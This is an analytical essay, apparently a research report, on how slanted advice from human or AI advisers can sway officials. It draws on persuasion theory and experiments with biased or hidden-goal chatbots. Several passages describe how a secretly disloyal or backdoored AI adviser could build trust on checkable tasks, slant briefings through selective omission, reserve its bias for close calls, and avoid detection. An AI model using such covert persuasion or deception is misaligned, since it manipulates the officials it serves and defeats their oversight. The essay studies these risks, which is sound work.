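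### A briefing on a general's command

Suppose a defence minister must decide whether to extend the command of General Haas, whose allies in the army want the extension. An even-handed page of advice might read as follows.

> You have until 15 March to decide who will lead Northern Command after General Haas's three-year term ends on 31 March. If you sign no order, the deputy becomes acting commander. During the term, readiness rose from 61% to 74% in the command and from 60% to 72% across the army. Annual resignations among the command's junior officers rose from 5% to 8%, while the army-wide rate stayed at 5%. Nobody has established how far General Haas caused either change. An inspector is examining contracts that the command awarded to a firm run by the general's former aide. The inquiry has made no finding and will report in May. The command's largest exercise of the year is in June,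 and planning starts on Monday. Staff put the chance of postponement at 10% under General Haas and 20% under a successor. Of the senior officers who answered a survey, 58% favoured an extension, but only a third answered. You could (1) appoint the deputy permanently, (2) extend General Haas's term to 30 June, after the exercise and the inquiry's report, (3) extend it for one year, or (4) reappoint the general for three years. Draft orders for all four options are attached.

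A version slanted toward the general's faction could use the same facts.

> **Urgent: continuity of command before the June exercise**
>
> Planning for Northern Command's largest exercise of the year starts on Monday, and General Haas's term ends on 31 March. Under General Haas, readiness has risen from 61% to 74%. Most senior officers who answered a recent survey favour an extension. Replacing the general now would deprive the command of three years of experience shortly before the exercise, and would double the risk of postponement. Resignations among junior officers have risen, but nobody has established that General Haas is the cause. An inquiry into some of the command's contracts has made no finding. The options are (A) to let the term lapse and hold the exercise under an acting commander, (B) to extend the term for one year, or (C) to reappoint General Haas for three years. A draft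 order for option B is attached.

Nothing on the second page is false. Each change also has an explanation that a conscientious staff officer might give.

| Edit | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The title says "urgent" and the 15 March deadline has gone | Planning really does start on Monday |
| The army-wide readiness figures have gone | The page is about one command |
| The survey's low response rate has gone | Details of method belong in an annex |
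| "Double the risk" replaces 10% and 20% | One phrase is quicker to read than two figures |
| The page describes a change of commander as a loss of experience | Staff are supposed to warn about costs |
| The doubt about cause now applies to resignations but not to readiness | Criticism of a named officer calls for more care than praise |
| The former aide and the inquiry's May date have gone | The page should not prejudge an unfinished inquiry |
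| The short extension and the deputy's permanent appointment have gone | Short terms disrupt planning, and three options fit on the page |
| Only one draft order is attached | Staff prepared the paperwork for the likeliest choice |

A sharp minister could catch some of this from the page alone, for instance by asking "double what?" or how many officers answered the survey. Leaving out the option of a short extension is more serious. That option would have let the minister see the inquiry's findings before committing to a full year, but the minister has little reason to think of it because the slanted page doesn't mention that the findings are due in May.

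All nine edits help General Haas, which is suspicious, but an officer who honestly admired him might have made them all without noticing the slant.

### When one briefing becomes the source for the next

Suppose the minister chooses option B. In April the prime minister's office asks for a few lines on each senior commander, and an assistant with no slant of its own summarises the ministry's briefing. It writes that General Haas raised readiness by 13 points and that the minister extended the command after considering a survey of senior officers and an inquiry that made no finding. In the autumn another assistant condenses those lines for a paper on candidates to lead the army: "General Haas raised readiness sharply and has the minister's confidence."

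The first summary left out the resignations, and the second left out the inquiry. The inspector will have reported by autumn, but the later assistant had no reason to look for the report. "Readiness has risen under General Haas" has become "General Haas raised readiness", a causal claim that the even-handed page expressly disclaimed. The extension, which the minister granted based on a slanted page, now counts as a separate point in the general's favour.

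According to conclusions reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the US Senate's intelligence committee found a "layering" effect in the Iraq estimate in 2004, in which analysts had built assessments on earlier judgements without carrying forward the uncertainties. Chains of AI systems can also drop uncertainties. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested a system in which AI agents interview a person, extract what they said and answer other people's questions about it. Each handover lost or distorted information, and the final answers presented stated facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

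Passing a text repeatedly through a model distorts it even without any slant, but in no particular direction. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a small model translated news items into another language and back 100 times. Through Thai, a story about a lorry driver fined for losing a load of slabs became one about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after an explosion. Through French, the model lost facts much more slowly. A government paper would pass through far fewer steps, and probably through better models.

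Even a weak slant can add up over a chain of summaries if each one favours the same side. If each summary keeps 75% of the facts that favour a general and 65% of those that don't, a favourable fact is about 15% more likely than an unfavourable one to survive the first summary. After five summaries, about 24% of the favourable facts remain (0.75⁵) and about 12% of the others (0.65⁵), so a favourable fact is about twice as likely to reach the reader. This calculation assumes that each summary draws only on the one before, though real staff sometimes go back to the original files. An inspector who checked each summary only against its immediate source would find the same small difference five times, and might reasonably dismiss it each time.

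## Why would a wary decision-maker still be moved?

A minister who suspects that the page on General Haas comes from the general's friends can give its praise less weight, wonder what it leaves out, and demand better reasons than usual before extending the command. If officials did this reliably, a faction would seem to gain nothing by slanting advice.

Economists have worked on this objection since the early 1980s, using mathematical models in which everyone reasons perfectly. The decision-maker in these models ignores loaded wording, applies the rules of probability correctly and always considers what the adviser wants. Few officials are that good, so an adviser who can move this ideal decision-maker can probably move a real one. But the results are theoretical rather than observed in governments, and some of the models' assumptions fit a ministry badly. In the models, discounting a known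 partisan's advice stops it from misleading the decision-maker on average. But discounting can't recover what the adviser held back, and it fails when the decision-maker is wrong about the adviser's motives.

### What a known partisan can still communicate

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) consider an adviser who knows a number that the decision-maker needs, can say anything about it without penalty, and wants a somewhat different decision. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the adviser reveals only which range the number falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

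For example, say a foreign navy poses a threat somewhere between 0 and 100, with every level equally likely. The official wants to spend exactly as much as the threat justifies, and the home navy's adviser always wants 10 more. If the official believed exact figures, the adviser would add 10 to each. The official would learn to subtract 10, the adviser would start adding 20, and soon no exact figure would be believable.

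The official can still believe the adviser if the adviser uses only two words, "low" for a threat below 30 and "high" for a threat above it. The official responds with the middle of each range, spending 15 on "low" and 65 on "high". An adviser who sees a threat of exactly 30 wants to spend 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, and so doesn't mind which word to use. Below 30 the adviser prefers 15, and above 30 the adviser prefers 65, so both do better if the adviser reports the range honestly.

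Spending averages 50 under this arrangement, the same as if the official knew every threat exactly. The objection is right in this case, because the navy gets no extra money on average from having its own adviser. But the official has lost a lot of information. When the threat is 35, the country spends 65, which is too much even for the adviser, who wanted 45. Crawford and Sobel found that the loss shrinks as the two sides' interests converge. An adviser who wanted to spend only 2 more than the official could credibly say which of five ranges the threat was in, while one who wanted to spend 25 more could not credibly communicate anything.

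### What silence gives away

Unlike Crawford and Sobel's adviser, who is free to lie, the adviser in Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) can only leave things out, which is closer to the slanted briefing on General Haas. Milgrom's example is a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. The buyer can tell when something is missing and assumes the worst about it.

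A salesman facing Milgrom's buyer discloses everything. If he has the best possible result, he will show it. The buyer can therefore infer from silence that the result is second-best or worse, so a salesman with the second-best result will show that too, and the same reasoning continues down to the worst. If officials could reason like this buyer, leaving out the inspector's May deadline would have hurt General Haas more than mentioning it.

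This depends on the buyer being able to detect every omission, which, as Milgrom points out, in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying a salesman whose stock of facts the buyer can't verify, but left that to others. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked the related question of why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. Part of his answer, which later economists have built on, is that shareholders don't know whether the manager has any news to report.

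An adviser can hide bad news even from a wary official if the official can't tell concealment from ignorance. Suppose a new aircraft has a test score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and there is a 50% chance that the air force's adviser has seen it. If the adviser doesn't mention a score, the official has to average over both possibilities, and the best estimate is 41. An adviser who wants the estimate to be high will therefore reveal any score above 41 and hide any below it, so the official will treat a hidden score of 20 as 41. Suspicion helps somewhat, since a trusting official would assume 50. But it also lowers the official's estimate to 41 when an honest adviser hasn't seen the score.

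If the official were 90% sure that the adviser had seen the score, the cut-off would fall to 24. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, later found that companies similarly withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the companies have received information. Officials who use an AI model usually have little way of knowing whether it has seen a given document. When a model searches a ministry's files, it may read the inspector's report and leave it out, or it may never find the report, and the finished page looks the same either way. A log of the documents it opened would put the official closer to the position of Milgrom's buyer.

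Milgrom also considers a buyer who can detect omissions but has time for only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A one-page briefing imposes the same limit. A minister who knows that the page contains the best three of 20 facts about a general can allow for the selection, but still won't know the other 17. Taking the three for a fair sample would lead the minister to think too well of the general.

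That mistake is easy to make in an unfamiliar subject. *Strategic Argumentation*, a theoretical study of selective advice, gives the example of a patient who doesn't know which factors matter in choosing a treatment and relies on a doctor who may be honest or may profit from one of the options.

### A security briefing with false alarms

So far the adviser has mainly kept the official ignorant. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that an adviser can also get a perfectly rational decision-maker to act more often in the adviser's favour. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses which tests and witnesses to use, then honestly reports the result to a judge. The same numbers apply to a security briefing.

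A faction wants an official to remove a rival officer, whether or not the officer is plotting. The chance of a plot is 30%, and the official will act if it reaches 50%. With no further information the official never acts. With a perfectly accurate investigation the official would act in 30% of such cases. The faction's adviser instead designs an investigation that detects every real plot but also raises a false alarm in three out of seven innocent cases. In 100 such cases, the results would be:

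| | Plotting | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| No alarm | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the official receives an alarm, the chance of a real plot is

0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%,

which is just enough to act on. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a decision-maker who is exactly undecided does what the adviser wants.) The official therefore acts in 60% of cases, twice as often as with accurate reports. The investigation misses no real plot, but half of its alarms are false.

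The official knows all this and still acts, because an alarm raises the chance of a plot to 50%. The official's beliefs only have to average out at the original 30%, and they do, because the chance is 50% in the six cases out of ten that bring an alarm and zero in the other four. The adviser flags as many innocent officers along with the guilty as the official will tolerate. With any more false alarms, the chance of a plot after an alarm would fall below 50%, and the official would ignore it.

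An official who acts at 50% considers a missed plot as bad as the removal of an innocent officer. By that standard the advice is useless, because an official who follows it is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as one who never acts. Following the adviser replaces 30 missed plots with 30 wrongful removals, when an honest investigation would have prevented both.

A stricter official is harder to exploit. The adviser can get the official to act in a share of cases equal to the initial probability of a plot divided by the certainty the official requires, up to 100%. If the initial probability were 30% and the official insisted on 90% certainty, that share would be 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, with only about three false alarms in 100 cases. The adviser gains most from *close calls*, where a small change in the advice could reverse the decision. If the initial probability were 45% and the official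 required 50% certainty, the adviser could get action in 90% of cases.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the adviser can't gain if the official already intends to do what the adviser wants. They also note that the gain may become very small as the number of possible actions grows. A decision about whether to dismiss someone is therefore probably more exposed to slanted advice than one about how much to spend, because the official can respond to weak evidence by adjusting spending slightly.

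### When the official doesn't know the rule

The 60% figure depends on several assumptions. The adviser and the official agree that the initial chance is 30%, and the official has no other source of information. The adviser reports whatever the investigation finds, even when it clears the officer. The official knows the adviser's rule, including the rate of false alarms.

An adviser who could break the rule would be tempted to raise the alarm every time, and an official who expected that would stop listening. In a thesis on trust in communication, Habu uses this problem to connect the two theories, applying Kamenica and Gentzkow's when the audience trusts the adviser to follow a rule and Crawford and Sobel's when it doesn't. One of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples of a real commitment is the legal duty of American prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. They also prove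 that an adviser without such a commitment can't gain more than one who has it.

A model may be better than a person at keeping to a rule, because its weights stay the same until someone changes them. But its user has to believe that nobody has changed them. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses official reports that a leader may be able to influence, and finds that the audience stops taking them at face value. If the official in the security example thought there was a one-in-three chance that someone had overridden the investigation to produce an alarm regardless of the evidence, an alarm would raise the official's estimate of the chance of a plot to only 41%, and the official would do nothing.

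When an adviser's loyalty is secret, the official doesn't know what rule it follows and has to guess whether it is honest, as most advisers presumably are. Suppose the official puts the chance of disloyalty at 10%, and assumes that an honest adviser reports accurately while a disloyal one always raises the alarm. If the chance of a plot was 30% beforehand, an alarm raises it to 81% (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1)), and the official acts. The official would start to ignore alarms only if the chance of disloyalty were above about 43% (3/7).

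The secretly disloyal adviser gets the official to act every time, whereas an adviser with a known rule could do so at most 60% of the time. The official is wary, and even allows for the worst kind of disloyalty, but thinks it unlikely. Secrecy can therefore be worth a great deal to the beneficiary. But even a trusting official would eventually notice if the adviser denounced every officer, so a disloyal adviser has a reason to be honest most of the time.

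### Earning trust and spending it

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analyses how long a disguised enemy should give honest advice. The decision-maker is unsure of the adviser's motives and can judge them only by what the adviser does. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend until the gain from misleading the decision-maker exceeds the value of keeping that reputation.

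An enemy adviser has to weigh the gain from betrayal now against the future influence it would lose if discovered. Suppose it expects to influence 20 routine promotions, each worth 1 to its faction. With 20 to lose, it wouldn't slant today's promotion if the official were likely to find out, but it would take that risk to choose the commander of the capital's garrison, which is worth 50. The official would get good advice on many small matters and then bad advice on the most important one. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study the reputations of people who run secret intelligence sources, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in models of this kind.

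A good record is weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks. Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that an adviser is disloyal. If half of disloyal advisers would slant their first report, an accurate first report should lower that estimate to 11%. If every disloyal adviser would wait for a later opportunity, the estimate should stay at 20%, however many accurate reports follow in the meantime. A year of flawless travel itineraries is no evidence about a model's loyalty, because a disloyal model would have produced the same ones.

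Lamerton and Roger trained models to behave like ordinary assistants unless a narrow condition was met. A model like that would build up a good record without planning to, because the condition would rarely arise.

Slanted advice is harder to detect than the betrayals in such models, which normally damage the adviser's reputation because the victim discovers them. A minister who extends General Haas's command never sees how the deputy would have done, and if the year goes badly there will be many other explanations. An AI adviser may therefore be able to use its reputation to benefit a faction without losing that reputation. Trust is also harder to earn on such questions, because nobody can confirm that the advice was good. The adviser probably earns its reputation on tasks that people can check, and officials extend that trust to questions where they can't.

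Theory also gives reason to doubt that a disguise can last. *Le Bureau des Légendes*, which models double agents whom two rival intelligence agencies have coerced into serving both, concludes that their position inevitably collapses, partly because small risks of exposure compound. At a 2% risk each month, for instance, an agent has less than an even chance of lasting three years. A planted model's position is easier than a double agent's, since it doesn't have to satisfy two suspicious employers. But each slanted page gives someone another chance to notice, which is a further reason to save the slant for close calls.

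### When an open bias helps

Some theorists argue that a decision-maker may do better with a biased adviser than a neutral one, provided the bias is known. Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that under certain reasonable circumstances a rational leader should seek advisers who share their inclination, a practice usually considered a vice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. A leader learns of dangers from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation in a way they could not from a neutral adviser's.

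Consider an official who is 85% sure that an air strike is wise, and who will order it unless that confidence falls below 50%. A neutral adviser supports 80% of wise strikes and 20% of unwise ones. If this adviser objects, the official's confidence falls to 59%, and the strike goes ahead. A known hawk supports 95% of wise strikes and 60% of unwise ones. If the hawk objects, the official's confidence falls to 41%, and the official cancels the strike. Only the hawk can change the decision, even though the hawk supports three times as many unwise strikes.

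This works only because the official knows about the bias. If the official thought the hawk was neutral, the same objection would leave confidence at 59%, and the strike would go ahead.

A bias in the wrong direction can make an adviser useless. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) models an official considering a project that has a known benefit to the official and an uncertain further effect, which the adviser can observe. Suppose the known benefit is 2 and the further effect lies anywhere between −10 and 10. The ideal adviser also gains 2 and so objects only when the further effect is below −2, which is when the official would want to stop. An adviser who loses 8 objects unless the further effect is above 8. That objection conveys so little that the official should go ahead anyway.

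Letterie and Swank argue that officials who need parliament's approval may have to choose an adviser closer to parliament's median member, because that adviser's endorsement will carry more weight there. A model that everyone believes is neutral could be attractive for the same reason, and a secret slant in it would then influence both the official and parliament.

People don't always use open biases this well. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2019) shows that a rational person choosing between two equally reliable sources with opposite biases should consult the one that shares their own leaning. In *How do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) ran a laboratory experiment that varied which source was the better choice. Many participants instead followed a rule of thumb, most often seeking confirmation regardless of which source was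 better. Officials could also consult both sides. Krishna and Morgan (1999) found that when two experts are fully informed, consulting both always helps if their biases are opposite and never helps if they lean the same way.

### When honest advisers hold back

Suspicion can also make advice worse. In *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), the adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants, but the decision-maker thinks the adviser might be biased. Suppose this adviser concludes that the air force deserves more money. If the minister already half-suspects the adviser of favoring the air force, recommending the increase will strengthen the suspicion and reduce the adviser's influence next year. The adviser may recommend against it for that reason. In the repeated version of the model, the adviser cares about reputation only so that good advice will have an effect later. Morris shows that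 if this concern is strong enough, the advice conveys no information.

An adviser's willingness to say things that arouse suspicion isn't reliable evidence of honesty. Chen and Ishida (2014) found circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take a politically incorrect position to protect their reputations.

AI developers could face the same pressure as Morris's adviser. To look impartial, a developer accused of favouring the air force might train its model to be especially hard on air force proposals, which would slant its advice toward the navy, or to avoid recommending anything.

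## Do people advised by a slanted model decide differently?

Researchers have given thousands of people a chatbot or writing assistant that secretly leaned one way. In most experiments so far, people's opinions and choices moved in the same direction on average, often without their noticing. But nearly all the participants were members of the public, and there is much less evidence about officials and officers.

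### Dividing a mayor's budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that most resembles government work. In it, 299 Americans, half Republicans and half Democrats, each played a mayor dividing leftover city money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Each proposed a split, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final decision. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral. Nobody told the participants that it might be biased.

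Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut the share for public safety by 6.6 points and raised the share for education by 5.0. These are changes from each group's first proposal, and some of the change might have happened with any adviser. But in 12 of 16 comparisons, the change differed significantly from the change among people of the same party who used the neutral chatbot.

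The biased versions used similar persuasion techniques to the neutral one but emphasised different things. The conservative version focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one on fairness and vulnerable residents. Selective emphasis of this kind can slant a briefing that contains no false statements.

Of the participants who had a biased chatbot, 54% recognised the bias, and they moved about as far as those who didn't. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result doesn't support the hope that officials will correct for a slant once they notice it.

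Fisher and colleagues also had the participants ask the chatbot about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The biased versions changed opinions on these topics too, with some exceptions. On topics that liberals usually favour, the liberal version changed opinions no more than the neutral one, because the neutral one also moved both parties in a liberal direction. An official who checks a suspect model against a supposedly neutral one could therefore be comparing it with another slanted model.

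### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI assistant that helps an official draft a memo can change what the official thinks, even if the official didn't ask for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as unaided writers to produce a paragraph supporting the assistant's side. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

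Some of the same researchers later tested weightier subjects. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised tests in education while an assistant suggested phrases in favour of testing. On a five-point scale, they ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote unaided. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggested words moved toward that position. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less.

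In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions on issues like fracking and the death penalty weeks before the writing task. People who used the biased assistant moved away from their earlier positions, while those who wrote unaided did not. Yet about three-quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

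The cause is uncertain. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people working with an opinionated assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on the ones it offers. For a staff officer drafting an option paper, this could matter more than a change of opinion. An officer who would otherwise have thought of a short extension for General Haas might not think of it with three other options already on the screen.

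A human author may approve AI-assisted text despite its distortions. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. AI assistance made the writers seem more opinionated and more competent. The writers objected to many of the distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. Readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and AI-assisted text that distorted more also persuaded them more. An official who receives an AI-assisted memo may therefore be reading a stronger opinion than its author holds.

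### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments test open persuasion, in which a model openly argues for a political position. They are less relevant to covert advice, but they give better evidence of how large the effects are and what causes them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Across the conditions tested, the models moved these ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

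A conversation with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. If slanted advice works in the same way, a minister who questions the assistant about its briefing may be swayed more than one who only reads it, and would do better to put the questions to someone else.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point.

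Post-training also mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the predicted gain from using 100 times as much computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen candidate replies would persuade best. Using it to choose replies made a small, openly available model at least as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions. A faction therefore wouldn't need to control a leading AI company to have a persuasive model, though it would still have to get the model into a ministry.

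The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were rated accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, and 78% under other instructions. However, the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. An adviser who sticks to true statements, as in the slanted briefing on General Haas, may therefore lose little influence and would be much harder to catch.

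AI is more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, at least in writing. In a follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

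AI's advantage came from volume and speed. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had coached. In a ministry, a human adviser who disagrees with the model could have the better case and still lose the argument because the model can write more in less time. That disadvantage might be smaller in a meeting, where people have to listen to one another, but these experiments covered only text.

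Studies of whether AI changes people's decisions, and not only their attitudes, have had mixed results. In the 2026 experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on donations. Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody, and they gave similar amounts in each case, even though they rated the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser. One possible reason is that the chatbot was an adviser rather than a fundraiser. The result does show that people can find an adviser convincing without acting differently because of it.

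### Advisers with a hidden goal

Some of the closest evidence on covert advice comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people use either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling participants. People chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that promoted those books, compared with 22.4% with a search engine that gave them better placement, which is barely above the 20% expected by chance.

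Few participants detected the steering, and fewer than 10% did when the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent. Most participants probably had no strong reason to prefer one unfamiliar book to another. Officials usually know more about their options and have more at stake than someone choosing a free book.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant could steer people toward harmful options. The researchers gave 233 people imaginary financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional problems, people whose assistant had a hidden goal switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases, compared with 13% for those with a neutral assistant. In the financial problems, the figure was about 60% with the hidden-goal assistant, compared with 28% or 36% with the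 neutral one (the paper gives both figures).

Most participants found the manipulative assistant helpful, including 87% of those with financial problems. Only 13% of that group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though the researchers hadn't asked about one. A second manipulative assistant, which the researchers had also given known psychological tactics, was no more successful at changing decisions and made participants more suspicious.

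Anthropic studied a similar trade-off in its 2024 sabotage evaluations. A model tried to steer people toward a wrong business decision, and the researchers measured how often it succeeded and how suspicious people became. The harder the model pushed, the more suspicious they grew. Telling people in advance to watch for sabotage made them more suspicious and substantially reduced the model's success. The later experiments by Sabour and Salvi and their colleagues suggest that an assistant can have a large effect without arousing much suspicion, at least when people have no reason to expect a hidden goal.

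### Do professionals resist better?

Experience in politics doesn't seem to protect people from framing. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), a study that didn't involve AI, Sheffer and colleagues tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. Framing strongly affected the risks the politicians were willing to take, and they stuck to whatever was presented as the status quo more than ordinary citizens did, so the choice of default in a briefing seems important.

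Most other evidence on professionals comes from studies of automation bias, which measure whether people accept a plainly wrong answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, an AI system or a human analyst usually made a recommendation, which might be wrong, and participants could change their answer. People with the least background in AI switched after 20% of AI recommendations, those with a moderate background after 25%, and those with the most after 16%. Some switches were to correct answers, so these rates measure influence rather than error. They suggest that an official who has just become comfortable with chatbots may be easier to influence than one who has never used them.

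Future officers did better than civilians on the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages are out of all trials on these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as accuracy in practice rounds.

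Military training may explain this, but the experiment can't establish that, because the civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time rather than 4.6%). That is sensible, but it would help a planted model that had behaved well during its tests.

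A study of radiologists is less reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The design resembles the strategy of earning trust and then exploiting it, and it misled many specialists within a single sitting.

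Experience helped there, as it did in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, where medical students were the most easily misled and doctors with at least 11 years' experience were the least. Some people also distrust AI too much. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged recommendations based on reports from the Dutch government's cyber security centre, and tended to disagree with those they thought came from AI.

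None of these experiments used a conversational model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* mentions a randomised trial that did, in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. No published experiment appears to have given serving officers, intelligence analysts or officials slanted advice from a language model.

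Findings about expertise in these tasks may not carry over well to slanted briefings. A cadet can compare the wing on the screen with the one in the guide, and a radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but a minister deciding whether to keep a general has no correct answer to check against. Expertise might still help if it made the minister ask what the briefing had left out. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, AI still had a 5.4-point advantage over human persuaders among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less.

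### Do warnings help?

Warnings sometimes reduce a model's influence, but they haven't reliably ended it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less. In the book experiment, "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference.

A warning worked better when it described the model as biased against the person reading it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most economists reject. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. This reduced persuasion by 28%. Without a warning, 34%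 of people reversed their opinion, compared with 22% of those given the strongest warning. In the transcripts, warned participants wrote and argued more.

A notice that mentioned bias without giving its direction had less effect. This suggests that a general disclaimer at the bottom of a government assistant's page would be a rather weak safeguard. A better warning would say whom the advice favours, but whoever writes it can't know that if the model's loyalty is secret.

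Warnings can also make people resist good advice. In this experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to be truthful and to argue for the economists' consensus, so the advice that warned participants resisted was probably right. A faction could discredit inconvenient advice without tampering with the model by spreading rumours that an unslanted model was biased against the minister's side.

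Warnings about errors may be more useful than warnings about bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. A warning can include how often a model misidentifies aircraft if someone has counted the mistakes, but an error rate for advice on which general to promote is much harder to calculate.

Accountability may help too. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people followed faulty automation less often when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But officials are accountable in many ways, and one who has to justify a decision to parliament might find a well-argued AI briefing more attractive as a result.

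### Effects over months and on larger decisions

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, whereas a slanted adviser might write a page every morning for years. The best evidence on duration comes from the 2025 persuasion experiments, in which between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. However, GPT-4o argued openly in those experiments, and participants did not act on their new opinions in the meantime. The studies by Fisher et al. and Williams-Ceci et al. measured only immediate or short-term effects. Repetition could strengthen a slant by making one side's facts more familiar, but it also makes the slant more likely to be discovered.

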